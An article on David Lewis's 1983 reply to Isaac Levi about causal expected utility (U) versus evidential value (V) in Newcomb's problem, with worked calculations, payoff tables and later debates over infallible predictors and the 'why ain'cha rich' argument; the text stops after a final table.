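# David Lewis's "Levi Against U-Maximization" and the dispute over causal expected utility in Newcomb's problem

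## Newcomb's problem and the two kinds of expected utility

"Levi Against U-Maximization" is a four-page note that the American philosopher David Lewis published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 1983. It is part of a dispute in decision theory, the study of rational choice, over acts that are good evidence for a desirable state of affairs but do nothing to bring it about. Evidential decision theorists, who follow Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* (1965), count such evidence in an act's favour. Causal decision theorists, including Lewis, count only what the act would bring about. Isaac Levi, a decision theorist at Columbia University, accepted neither theory. He denied that people can assign probabilities to their own options while they are still deliberating. According to Lewis's abstract for the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis*, Levi also claimed that the causal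 theory of Allan Gibbard and William Harper gives contradictory recommendations without further principles.

The evidential and causal theories recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published at the end of the 1960s. An agent can take either an opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000 (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record of foreseeing choices like this one has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this when choosing.

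| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for two-boxing comes from comparing the rows one column at a time. If the opaque box contains the million, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more either way, and nothing the agent does now can change which column is actual. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing.

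Most of the people who wrote to *Scientific American* about the puzzle favored taking one box. Nozick went through the first 148 letters for Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 column in the magazine, and counted 89 readers for taking one box and 37 for taking both. (The rest proposed some way of cheating or thought the set-up impossible.) The majority reasoned that people who take one box almost certainly get a million dollars, while people who take both almost certainly get only a thousand.

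### V, and why one-boxing maximizes it

Gibbard and Harper called the quantity behind the majority's reasoning *value*, or V:

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × D(O), summed over the possible outcomes O

Here A is an act, P(O | A) is the agent's credence (degree of belief, expressed as a probability) in O conditional on A, and D(O) is how desirable O is. An outcome describes what happens in enough detail to settle everything the agent cares about. If the agent cares only about money and values each extra dollar equally, the four sums in the table serve as the outcomes and D is the number of dollars.

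Nozick spoke only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Put the accuracy at 90%, the figure in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), and suppose that it holds whichever act the agent chooses. Then:

V(one-boxing) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing has the higher V even if the predictor is much less accurate than this. Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out that any accuracy above 50.05% is enough. Lewis used a more general form of this threshold in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). One-boxing has the higher V whenever the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001.

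### When dominance reasoning is legitimate

Someone who favours one-boxing has to explain what is wrong with the dominance argument, and can start from the fact that such arguments sometimes fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He overlooks the fact that studying makes passing more likely. Dominance reasoning therefore has to be restricted to cases where the states are independent of the acts.

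Many of Gardner's correspondents restricted dominance reasoning to states that are probabilistically independent of the choice. The presence of the million is not, so under their restriction the dominance argument does not apply and the agent should go by V. They could also point out that whether the predictor is right *is* independent of the choice, and that neither act dominates when the possibilities are divided that way, because two-boxing pays less than one-boxing if the predictor is right and more if the predictor is wrong.

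Nozick formulated this restriction in his original essay but gave it up because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease that any child of his will also have; T did not carry the gene. The gene also produces a tendency towards the scholarly life. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and would somewhat prefer to be an academic, however long he lives. Choosing graduate school would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should therefore play baseball. The choice affects only the man's estimate of who his father is.

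So probabilistic dependence is not enough to defeat a dominance argument. Nozick concluded that what matters is whether the acts *influence* the states. He acknowledged that the parallel case does not by itself justify taking both boxes, since whatever makes that case clear and Newcomb's problem hard might also be a reason to decide them differently. But anyone who takes one box and also goes to graduate school needs to explain why they treat the two cases differently.

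### U, and why two-boxing maximizes it

Causal theorists object to V because it uses the conditional probability P(O | A), defined as P(O and A) divided by P(A). To find it, the agent rules out every possibility in which A is not done and takes the share of the remaining credence that goes to O. The result reflects any correlation between A and O, whatever its source. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads on the next toss becomes more probable, though the first toss has no effect on the second.

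Robert Stalnaker proposed a remedy in a letter to Lewis in 1972, and Gibbard and Harper developed it and made it public in 1978. In place of the probability of O given A, the agent uses the probability of a conditional: if A were done, O would result. Logicians write this conditional as A □→ O and call it a counterfactual, even when A may yet turn out to be what the agent does. Gibbard and Harper called the resulting quantity *utility*, or U:

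U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × D(O), summed over the possible outcomes O

U-maximization is the rule that a rational agent chooses an act with the highest U.

To apply it to Newcomb's problem, the agent needs the probability that one-boxing would yield the million. It would do so just in case the million is already in the box, that is, just in case the predictor foresaw one-boxing. Suppose the agent's credence in that is 0.7. The same 0.7 is the probability that two-boxing would yield $1,001,000, because the choice has no effect on the contents of the box. So:

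U(one-boxing) = 0.7 × $1,000,000 + 0.3 × $0 = $700,000

U(two-boxing) = 0.7 × $1,001,000 + 0.3 × $1,000 = $701,000

The 0.7 makes no difference to the ranking. Write p for the agent's credence that one-boxing was predicted, and the gap between the two acts is

[p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000] − p × $1,000,000 = $1,000

for every p from 0 to 1. This is the dominance argument again in the form of an expected-utility calculation. What it needs is that p be the same in both lines. Gibbard and Harper secured this with a definition, which Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out: a state is causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would hold given the one act exactly when it would hold given the other.

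It helps to see how the 0.7 and the 90% fit together. An agent who has both must also have a credence of 0.75 that they will one-box, since 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. (Levi would object to that number, but it is useful for the bookkeeping.) The agent's credences then look like this:

| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.75 |
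| Agent two-boxes | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

V for one-boxing depends only on the top row, where the chance that the opaque box is full is 0.675 out of 0.75, or 90%. U for one-boxing depends on the column totals. The 0.225 in the second row is the probability that the agent takes both boxes and the opaque one is empty. One-boxing *would have* paid nothing in that case, so for U the 0.225 is part of the 0.3 chance of ending up with $0. It is left out of V because the agent does not one-box in that case.

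U-maximizers take both boxes, expecting to find the opaque one empty, and it usually is. One-boxers ask them why, if they are so smart, they have so little money. Lewis answered that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because before they chose, the predictor had already reserved it for people who would choose irrationally. This answer presupposes that one-boxing is irrational, so Lewis did not think it should convert anyone. He conceded that one-boxers can consistently deny that they are irrational and treat their winnings as proof, and he called the dispute a standoff.

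### How to read the conditional

The calculation of U depends on what "if A were done" means, and the English phrase is ambiguous. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man known to be obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep. Having gone to bed at midnight and got up at 8, he remarks that if he had got up at 6, he would have gone to bed at 10. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual because it reasons from a supposed change back to an earlier difference. Read that way, "if I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it" is also true, and one-boxing gets the higher U. Lewis distinguished backtracking counterfactuals from ordinary ones and held that only the ordinary kind should guide choice. *Two-boxing is irrational* rejects his conclusion in favor of two-boxing, but allows that Gibbard and Harper can simply stipulate the reading they need.

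Dorst argues that U-maximizers should one-box after all. If the predictor is reliable, he says, then it is right in nearly all nearby possible worlds, including the nearest ones in which the agent takes one box. The million is there in those worlds, so "if I took one box, I would get the million" is true. But this assumes that the predictor is still right in the nearest worlds where the agent takes one box. On Lewis's account of ordinary counterfactuals, the nearest world in which an agent acts differently has the same past as ours until shortly before the act. The prediction is part of that past, so it stays the same in that world and is wrong there.

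Dorst has a better point against the definition of causal independence. Whether someone was, a year ago, exactly one year away from going to the zoo depends counterfactually on whether they go today, yet today's visit cannot have caused anything a year ago. So counterfactual dependence and causal dependence are not quite the same. However, the example works because the description of the past state includes today's act, which is not true of "there is a million dollars in the box".

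### Lewis's version

Lewis had a different worry about Gibbard and Harper's formula, which he addressed in *Causal decision theory* (1981). The formula requires that there always be a fact about which outcome an act would have. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives an example of what goes wrong when there isn't. Someone offers to sell you, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If you bought it, you would lose either $99 or $100. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would have landed. Then "if I bought the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I bought the bet, I would lose $100" are both false. Each gets probability zero, so the U of buying the bet is zero, and buying it looks as good as declining it.

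Lewis built his theory on *dependency hypotheses* instead. A dependency hypothesis is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what the agent does now. Exactly one of them is true, and the agent is usually unsure which. Writing K for a dependency hypothesis, Lewis's formula is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K), summed over the dependency hypotheses K

A dependency hypothesis may specify chances where there is no definite fact about the result. For the coin, it would specify that buying the bet gives an even chance of each loss, so buying has a U of −$99.50, as it should.

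In Newcomb's problem only two dependency hypotheses matter. On the first, one-boxing would yield $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000; on the second, one-boxing would yield nothing and two-boxing $1,000. With credences of 0.7 in the first and 0.3 in the second, Lewis's formula for U again gives $700,000 for one-boxing and $701,000 for two-boxing. V can be calculated from the same hypotheses, and the only change is that P(K | A) replaces P(K), so the 0.7 becomes 0.9 for one-boxing and 0.1 for two-boxing. Unlike an agent who maximizes U, an agent who maximizes V treats the act under consideration as evidence about which hypothesis is true.

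Lewis thought that his theory and its rivals had more in common than they seemed to. Gallow spells out assumptions under which Lewis's U and Gibbard and Harper's U are equal for every act. There must always be a fact about which outcome each act would have, and each outcome must amount to an act together with a state of the world. The outcomes must also settle everything the agent cares about, so that no two ways of realizing the same outcome differ in value.

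## Levi's charge of contradiction and Lewis's answer

Levi made his charge in *A note on newcombmania* (1982), a six-page article in the *Journal of Philosophy*. Part of the article criticized Terence Horgan, a defender of one-boxing. According to Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, Levi accused Horgan of confusing the probability of a choice given a prediction with the probability of a prediction given a choice. His complaint about Gibbard and Harper was that U-maximization would give contradictory recommendations unless they added further principles to it.

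In *Levi Against U-Maximization*, Lewis (1983) replied that the theory needs very little. His abstract in the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis* lists two "further principles" (the quotation marks are his). One is a ban on fallacies of equivocation, which use an expression in two senses within one argument, and the other is a stipulation that outcomes be completely specific about whatever the agent cares about. The ban applies to all reasoning, not just to reasoning about U, and Gibbard and Harper had already made the stipulation explicitly, so if Lewis is right, Levi was not asking for anything new.

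The two-sentence abstract contains no examples, so the calculations below are illustrations, not Levi's or Lewis's. They show how U-maximization can seem contradictory if someone equivocates or the outcomes are not specific enough.

### Equivocating about the predictor's accuracy

The original table for Newcomb's problem has a column for each prediction. One can also draw a table whose columns are the prediction's being correct and its being incorrect:

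| | Prediction correct | Prediction incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The payoffs are the same as before, except that the two in the bottom row have changed places. Neither act dominates now, so the agent has to consider how probable the columns are. The predictor is 90% accurate, and it seems natural to put 0.9 on "correct" in both rows:

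One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Two-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

With the original table and a credence of 0.7 that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, U was $700,000 for one-boxing and $701,000 for two-boxing. If both methods were legitimate ways to calculate U, U-maximization would imply that the same agent, with the same beliefs and desires, should both one-box and two-box.

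But U needs the probability that the prediction *would be* correct if the agent did the act in question. If the agent took one box, the prediction would be correct just in case the predictor had foreseen one-boxing, and the probability of that is 0.7. If the agent took both boxes, the prediction would be correct just in case the predictor had foreseen two-boxing, and the probability of that is 0.3. So:

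U(one-boxing) = 0.7 × $1,000,000 + 0.3 × $0 = $700,000

U(two-boxing) = 0.3 × $1,000 + 0.7 × $1,001,000 = $701,000

These are the same figures as before. The redrawn table was harmless, and the trouble came from the phrase "the probability that the prediction is correct", which can stand for either of two quantities:

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the prediction is correct, given that the agent does this | 0.9 | 0.9 |
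| Probability that the prediction would be correct if the agent did this | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Someone who puts the 0.9s into the formula has calculated V and called it U.

The slip is easy to make because English uses "if" for both quantities. Lewis observed in 1981 that one-boxers are convinced by indicative conditionals such as "if I take one box I will be a millionaire". On the usual view, the agent's confidence in such a conditional should match the conditional probability, which is 0.9. Two-boxers can agree with all of this and still take both boxes, because they act on the counterfactual conditional "if I took only one box, I would be $1,000 poorer".

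### Who controls whether the prediction is correct

Craig takes the redrawn table from Ferejohn and thinks it vindicates one-boxing. He follows the political scientist Steven Brams, who held that the table is appropriate as long as the predictor has no control over whether its predictions are right. Craig adds that the table avoids Lewis's objection because it does not include what the predictor predicts.

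For a causal theorist, though, what matters is whether the *agent* has any control over the columns, and here the agent does. The prediction has already been made. If it was one-boxing, the agent can make it correct by taking one box and incorrect by taking two. Leaving the prediction out of the table hides the fixed fact that the act will match or fail to match, but the columns still depend on the act. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* makes a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two partners does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A table whose columns are "partner plays like you" and "partner plays unlike you" does not show that defecting is the dominant strategy.

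The table does suit an evidential theorist, since the probability of "correct" is 0.9 whichever act the agent chooses. *Evidential and Causal Decision* explains that evidential theorists require states that are probabilistically independent of the acts, while causal theorists require causal independence. "One-boxing predicted" meets the causal requirement, but "correct" does not.

Lewis's own formula goes wrong in the same way if it is applied to the wrong set of possibilities. A contributor to the online discussion *Decision theory and partition dependence* points out that a person could "blindly" plug in "correct" and "wrong" as descriptions of the prediction, in which case the formula may favour one-boxing. With the figures used here, it gives $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. Lewis excluded this by requiring the possibilities to be dependency hypotheses, which the agent's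 present act cannot affect.

### Does the ban settle which reading to use?

A ban on equivocation requires the agent to use one reading of "if" throughout, but it leaves open which one. This matters because Horgan, like Dorst decades later, argued for a reading on which the prediction would have been different if the choice had been. Suppose that on this reading the prediction would have a 0.9 probability of being correct whichever act the agent chose. Then one-boxing would have a 0.9 probability of yielding $1,000,000, and two-boxing would have a 0.1 probability of yielding $1,001,000. Both the original table and the redrawn one would then give expected values of $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

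So there's no contradiction on either reading. On the ordinary reading, both tables favour two-boxing, and on Horgan's backtracking reading, both favour one-boxing. The advice conflicts only if one changes the reading along with the table.

Horgan, as Craig reports it, justified the backtracking reading by arguing that the agent is virtually certain the predictor has not made a mistake, whatever the agent believes about which act they will choose. He concluded that worlds in which the predictor errs are irrelevant to the decision. Ellery Eells objected that this is circular, because the certainty is independent of the choice only if one has already adopted the backtracking reading. Horgan replied that he meant independence from the agent's *beliefs* about the choice, which involves no counterfactuals. But he came to think the debate was a "hopeless stalemate", since two-boxers can consistently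 decline to defend their reading in terms that don't presuppose it, though Craig thinks Horgan gave up too soon.

Horgan's reply seems to answer the charge of circularity, but the step from certainty to irrelevance is weak, because being sure that a guess is correct is no reason to think it would have been correct whatever I did. Suppose a friend writes "left" on a piece of paper, and I read it and then hide a coin in my left hand. I'm certain that my friend's guess is right, but it would have been wrong if I had used my right hand.

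In any case, Gibbard and Harper made clear which reading they intended. In a passage that Craig quotes, they say that the utility of an act should be its "genuine expected efficacy in bringing about ...". A backtracking conditional doesn't measure efficacy. One can reject their theory for using the ordinary reading, as Horgan in effect did, but that is different from saying that it contradicts itself.

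### Outcomes that are too coarse

A second apparent contradiction arises even if the agent uses the right probabilities throughout. So far, "correct" and "incorrect" have been columns, and the outcomes have been sums of money. If someone instead treats "the prediction is correct" and "the prediction is incorrect" as the outcomes, the formula for U needs a desirability for each.

The obvious way to get one is to average over the ways in which the outcome might come about. This takes an act credence, so let the agent again have a credence of 0.75 that they will one-box. (Levi would reject the number, though he could still use it against opponents who accept such credences.) Since the predictor is equally accurate about both acts, the agent's credence in one-boxing is also 0.75 given that the prediction is correct, and 0.75 given that it is incorrect. So:

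D(correct) = 0.75 × $1,000,000 + 0.25 × $1,000 = $750,250

D(incorrect) = 0.75 × $0 + 0.25 × $1,001,000 = $250,250

The probabilities are the causal ones from before, 0.7 and 0.3:

U(one-boxing) = 0.7 × $750,250 + 0.3 × $250,250 = $600,250

U(two-boxing) = 0.3 × $750,250 + 0.7 × $250,250 = $400,250

One-boxing now wins by $200,000, and this time nobody has equivocated about "if".

The formula is mistaken because it evaluates each act separately using $750,250, which is an average over both acts. A correct prediction is worth $1,000 to someone who takes both boxes, but the calculation for two-boxing uses $750,250, most of which comes from cases in which they take one box. An incorrect prediction is worth $1,001,000 to a two-boxer, but the calculation uses $250,250.

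The result doesn't depend on the agent's leaning towards one-boxing. Write a for the act credence in one-boxing and keep the predictor at 90%. The gap between the two acts is then

U(one-boxing) − U(two-boxing) = $800,000 × (2a − 1)²

which is never negative. The acts tie if a is exactly 0.5, and otherwise one-boxing comes out ahead. An agent who is 75% confident of *two*-boxing gets another $200,000 advantage for one-boxing, but for a different and rather odd reason. For this agent "incorrect" has the higher average, $750,750, because it mostly covers cases in which they take both boxes and find the million. One-boxing would probably make the prediction incorrect, so the formula recommends it. But an agent who took one box and thereby made the prediction incorrect would get nothing at all.

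Gibbard and Harper's stipulation rules all of this out. The agent cares about money, and "the prediction is correct" does not determine how much the agent gets, so it is not an outcome in their sense. If one divides it into "correct, and the agent gets $1,000,000" and "correct, and the agent gets $1,000", and divides "incorrect" the same way, U is again $700,000 and $701,000. The act credence also no longer affects U, because there is nothing left to average.

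### Is the stipulation a patch?

Gibbard and Harper made the stipulation in 1978, four years before Levi's article, which counts against the suspicion that the causal theorist is just disqualifying whatever descriptions give the wrong answer. There are also better reasons for the stipulation.

Ordinary decisions need it too. Suppose a homeowner considering fire insurance lists the outcomes as "fire" and "no fire". Buying a policy does not change the chance of a fire, so buying and not buying get the same U, whatever the premium or cover. But being insured does make a difference, because it changes who pays for the damage, and the list leaves that out.

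Nor is the problem peculiar to U. Gibbard and Harper's formula for V uses the same desirabilities, and with "correct" and "incorrect" as its outcomes it gives

0.9 × $750,250 + 0.1 × $250,250 = $700,250

for both acts. An evidential theorist who made this mistake would be indifferent between one box and two.

Once the outcomes are specific enough, dividing them further does not change U. Suppose the agent does not care whether the million comes in new or used notes. Splitting the outcome in two divides its probability of 0.7 into, say, 0.4 and 0.3, but each finer outcome is still worth $1,000,000, so the total is the same. (This assumes that there is a fact about which of the finer outcomes the act would have.) Every division the stipulation allows therefore gives the same U. This answers the charge of contradiction, which requires two admissible calculations that disagree.

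Evidential theorists have an advantage here, however, because they can replace the desirability of an outcome with the desirability of the act and the outcome together. V is then the same for any partition, no matter how coarse. With "correct" and "incorrect", V is again $900,000 and $101,000.

Causal theorists can make the same replacement, but they can't then use any partition they like. Lewis had dealt with this in *Causal decision theory* (1981). He called a partition *rich* if, for every act A, every dependency hypothesis K and every member S of the partition,

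V(A and S) = V(A and K and S)

whenever the combination is possible. In other words, once the agent knows the act and which member of the partition is true, learning how things depend on the act would not change how good the situation is. For a rich partition, and assuming that there is always a fact about which S an act would lead to,

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × V(A and S), summed over the members S

This requirement is weaker than Gibbard and Harper's. "Correct" and "incorrect" are not specific outcomes, but they form a rich partition, because the act and the correctness of the prediction together determine how much money the agent gets. Lewis's formula therefore gives $700,000 and $701,000.

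Some restriction has to remain, because otherwise the "partition" could have a single member, "something happens". Something would certainly happen if the agent took one box, so the formula gives one-boxing a U of 1 × V(one-boxing), or $900,000, and by the same reasoning gives two-boxing $101,000. The causal formula now gives the same values as the evidential one, because it relies entirely on V, which does not distinguish what an act would cause from what it is evidence for. This partition is not rich, because one-boxing is worth $900,000 on average but $1,000,000 on the hypothesis that the million is in the box.

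Richness therefore ensures that the causal part of the formula deals with every causal question that affects the value of the act, so it is not an arbitrary requirement. A contributor to *Decision theory and partition dependence* makes a related point about versions of causal decision theory, such as James Joyce's, that give the same answer for every partition. They use probabilities of conditionals, and to assign those one must already have a view about which facts the act does not affect. The contributor suspects that the difference between choosing a partition openly and building one into the probabilities is "just a cosmetic difference". That seems right to me about Newcomb's problem, where everyone agrees on what the act can affect.

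Neither condition removes the practical difficulty that hardly anyone can describe an outcome in enough detail to settle everything they care about. Even "$1,000,000" leaves open what the money will buy and whether it will make its owner happy. Real decision tables all use fairly coarse outcomes, and one has to judge whether the missing details matter. Leaving them out is usually harmless if they would be worth about the same whichever act led to the outcome. A million dollars is worth about as much to a one-boxer as to a two-boxer, but a correct prediction is worth more to a one-boxer, who gets the million, than to a two-boxer, who doesn't.

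### The later exchange

Levi replied to Lewis in *The wrong box* (1983), an article more than twice as long as Lewis's note. It appeared in the same volume of the *Journal of Philosophy* and begins on page 534, where Lewis's note ends. The dispute continued in 1985 with a reply to Levi by Eells and a further piece by Levi, "Epicycles".

Lewis's note is not reprinted in the second volume of his *Philosophical Papers* (1986), though it is sometimes said to be. That volume contains the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis*, which marks "Causal Decision Theory" as "reprinted in this volume" but gives only the original publication details and an abstract for "Levi Against U-Maximization". The abstract is itself evidence, since the bibliography provides abstracts only for works that Lewis did not reprint in either volume.

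## What it means to say that the predictor is reliable

Levi's *Newcomb's many problems* (1975) distinguishes two things that "reliable" can mean. The first is that, given the choice, the prediction is probably right: the predictor foresaw the choices of, say, 90% of the people who take one box and 90% of the people who take both. The second is that, given the prediction, the choice probably matches it: 90% of the people whom the predictor expects to take one box do so, and so do 90% of those whom it expects to take both. Only the first is enough by itself to make maximizing V conflict with dominance.

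The agent in Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) believes that the prediction will "almost certainly" be correct, which fits either reading. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* uses the first, as did the earlier calculation of V for a 90% accurate predictor. To calculate V on the second reading, the agent also needs a credence about what the predictor predicted.

Suppose that each choice matches its prediction with probability 0.9, but that the predictor expects only one person in 10,000 to take one box. Among a million players, the numbers would be:

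| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who take one box | 90 | 99,990 | 100,080 |
| Players who take both | 10 | 899,910 | 899,920 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The predictor is right about 900,000 of the million players. But of the 100,080 who take one box, only 90 find anything in it. So:

V(one-boxing) = (90 / 100,080) × $1,000,000 ≈ $899

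V(two-boxing) = $1,000 + (10 / 899,920) × $1,000,000 ≈ $1,011

V now favours two-boxing, as dominance does. Almost everyone who takes one box is somebody the predictor got wrong.

The example works only if the agent starts with an extreme credence. With 90% matching, V favours two-boxing only if the agent's credence in one of the two predictions is below about 1 in 8,900; otherwise it favours one-boxing. A very good overall record also limits how far the two readings can diverge. If the predictor errs with probability e and the agent's credence in one-boxing is a, the probability of an error given one-boxing is at most e/a. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a credence of 0.1, this bound is 1%.

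Eells argued in 1984 that Levi's analysis is not a genuine solution to Newcomb's problem. Levi showed that V and dominance do not conflict in some stories that sound like Newcomb's problem. This leaves the original dispute unresolved, because anyone can restore the conflict by stipulating the first reading.

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, also trace the conflict to an incomplete description. They argue that the two recommendations presuppose incompatible Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how the probabilities of some variables depend on others. But the conflict between V and U remains, because an agent with a single consistent set of credences can calculate both and still has to decide which to maximize. The earlier figures of 0.7 and 0.9 illustrate how both can be calculated.

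### The infallible predictor

Levi's ambiguity disappears if the predictor never errs. In that case, it correctly predicted the choice of everyone who takes one box, and everyone it expected to take one box does so. Levi raised this case, and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld used it to argue against causal decision theory in 1984.

The agent is now certain of getting $1,000,000 if they take one box and $1,000 if they take both. Seidenfeld therefore saw this as a choice under certainty, in which one only has to take the larger of two known payoffs. The agent is certain that nobody will get the other two payoffs in the table, $0 and $1,001,000.

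A U-maximizer still takes both boxes, because U does not depend on the predictor's accuracy. If the agent's credence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing is again 0.7, U gives a weight of 0.7 to a payoff of $1,001,000, because that is the probability that taking both boxes *would* yield that sum. The weight may seem absurd, since the agent is certain not to receive the $1,001,000. In the cases it covers, the agent actually takes one box, collects the million and leaves $1,000 behind.

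The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this reply to Howard Sobel, who had discussed such cases in *Infallible predictors* (1988). One-boxing is certain to yield the million, but the one-boxer would still have done better by taking both boxes. Sobel thus rejects the premise that certainty about the payoff *given* each act makes this a choice under certainty. For a causal theorist, a choice under certainty requires the agent to be certain what each act would bring about, and an agent who does not know whether the box is full lacks that certainty. Seidenfeld has to deny that an extra $1,000 can be a reason to take both boxes when the agent is certain that nobody will ever get it on top of the million.

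Sobel's reply appeals to dominance, but two-boxers have other arguments. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells offer counterexamples to the causal dominance principle and instead defend two-boxing with a principle that links rational choice to guidance and to maximizing actual value.

Sobel's reply works if "infallible" means that the predictor is in fact always right. Suppose instead it means that the predictor would have been right whatever the agent did. Then taking both boxes would yield only $1,000, taking one would yield $1,000,000, and a U-maximizer should take one. But it is hard to see how there could be such a predictor unless the choice affected the earlier prediction, or something prevented the agent from choosing differently, in which case there would be no decision to make.

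*Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* concerns the weaker sense, in which it is certain that the prediction is in fact correct. It argues that treating this case differently from one with a fallible predictor is irrational and results from a well-documented cognitive illusion. On the first reading of reliability, raising the accuracy from 99.99% to 100% changes the V of each act by only $100 and leaves the $1,000 gap in U unchanged. So somebody who takes both boxes at 99.99% and one box at 100% follows neither theory. This doesn't settle which of the two choices they should change. Seidenfeld can argue from the infallible predictor to the nearly infallible one, and Sobel can argue in the opposite direction.

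### The price of a friend's winnings

Seidenfeld's companion argument is about the fair price for the winnings from somebody else's choice. Suppose a friend faces the infallible predictor, and you can buy whatever the friend wins. The winnings are worth $1,000,000 to you if the friend takes one box and $1,000 if the friend takes both. Causal theorists have to agree, since they would soon go broke if they paid more for a two-boxer's winnings than for a one-boxer's. But the friend has the same information as you and also wants money, so Seidenfeld asks why the friend should prefer to take both boxes.

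The causal theorist can accept the prices but deny that what the proceeds are worth to a buyer determines which option the friend should choose. A buyer only needs to estimate how much money there will be, and the friend's choice is excellent evidence about that, but the friend needs to know what difference the choice makes.

Nozick's example of the man with the uncertain father can illustrate the gap. Someone buying a bet that the man will live to sixty should pay more for it if the man chooses baseball, but that gives the man no reason to choose baseball. Seidenfeld could reply that the two cases differ, but he would still need a reason to think that the friend should choose according to the buyer's prices.

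### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers can also appeal to the fact that they are richer. Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that it is no use saying that rational people choose the option with the highest expected return, because "expected return" here just means V. The better argument is that one-boxers do better on average, and the best explanation for this is that they choose rationally.

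Wells replies with a case in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box if the player appears to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and grows rich. Green, who doesn't have blue eyes, takes both and makes $1,000 most months. Blue is richer because Blue has better opportunities, and gives up $1,000 each time by leaving the other box. Wells argues that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem relies on a brain scan, one-boxers are rich for the same sort of reason, since they tend to have the property that the scan detects.

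The comparison is imperfect because Blue already knows the colour of their eyes. One-boxing therefore gives Blue no evidence that the box is full, and taking both boxes maximizes V. A player who does not know the result of the brain scan does get such evidence from one-boxing. So the case of Blue and Green undermines the inference from wealth to rationality, but it does not prove that one-boxing is irrational.

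In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis explained why one-boxers need not accept his answer that the riches were reserved for the irrational, so the argument ends in a standoff. A choice has the highest V if the agent expects the predictor to have richly "pre-rewarded" that choice alone. Lewis used this term to avoid suggesting that the choice causes the reward.

To prove this, Lewis imagined that the predictor changes sides and announces that it will leave the million only if it foresees the *V-irrational* choice, whichever that is. Let x be the agent's credence that the million is there given one-boxing, and y the same given two-boxing. There are three cases:

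- If x − y is less than 0.001, one-boxing is V-irrational. The predictor rewards it, so x is close to 1 and y is close to 0, which contradicts the assumption.
- If x − y is exactly 0.001, neither choice is V-irrational. The predictor never leaves the million, so x and y are both 0, another contradiction.
- If x − y is more than 0.001, two-boxing is V-irrational. The predictor rewards that, so x is close to 0 and y is close to 1, again a contradiction.

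The story is therefore impossible. The predictor can richly reward V-irrationality in advance only if the reward comes as a surprise, and two-boxers in the original problem can't claim to be surprised, because they knew what to expect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, causal theorists can still agree that it would be rational to prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box.

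Another of Wells's cases makes the standoff look less even. The player can look inside the opaque box before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. Once the player has looked, V and U both recommend taking both boxes. V-maximizers can foresee this, and with a 90% accurate predictor they would pay up to $799,000 not to look. Yet people who look and then take one box anyway, even an empty one, are richer on average than V-maximizers. This does not refute Lewis's proof, since a player who can see the million learns nothing about it from choosing. But it means evidential theorists also have to explain how people can get rich while choosing badly.

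Wells then tries to turn the argument from riches against V. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, and the player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has foreseen which the player will do and controls a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the player to take it for free, and off if the box holds the bill and the predictor expects the player to pay. In the other two cases, a second coin decides whether the light is on. The player can look at the light or spend $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

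With a perfect predictor, paying for the box has the higher V whatever the light shows:

| | V of paying $3,000 | V of taking the box for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

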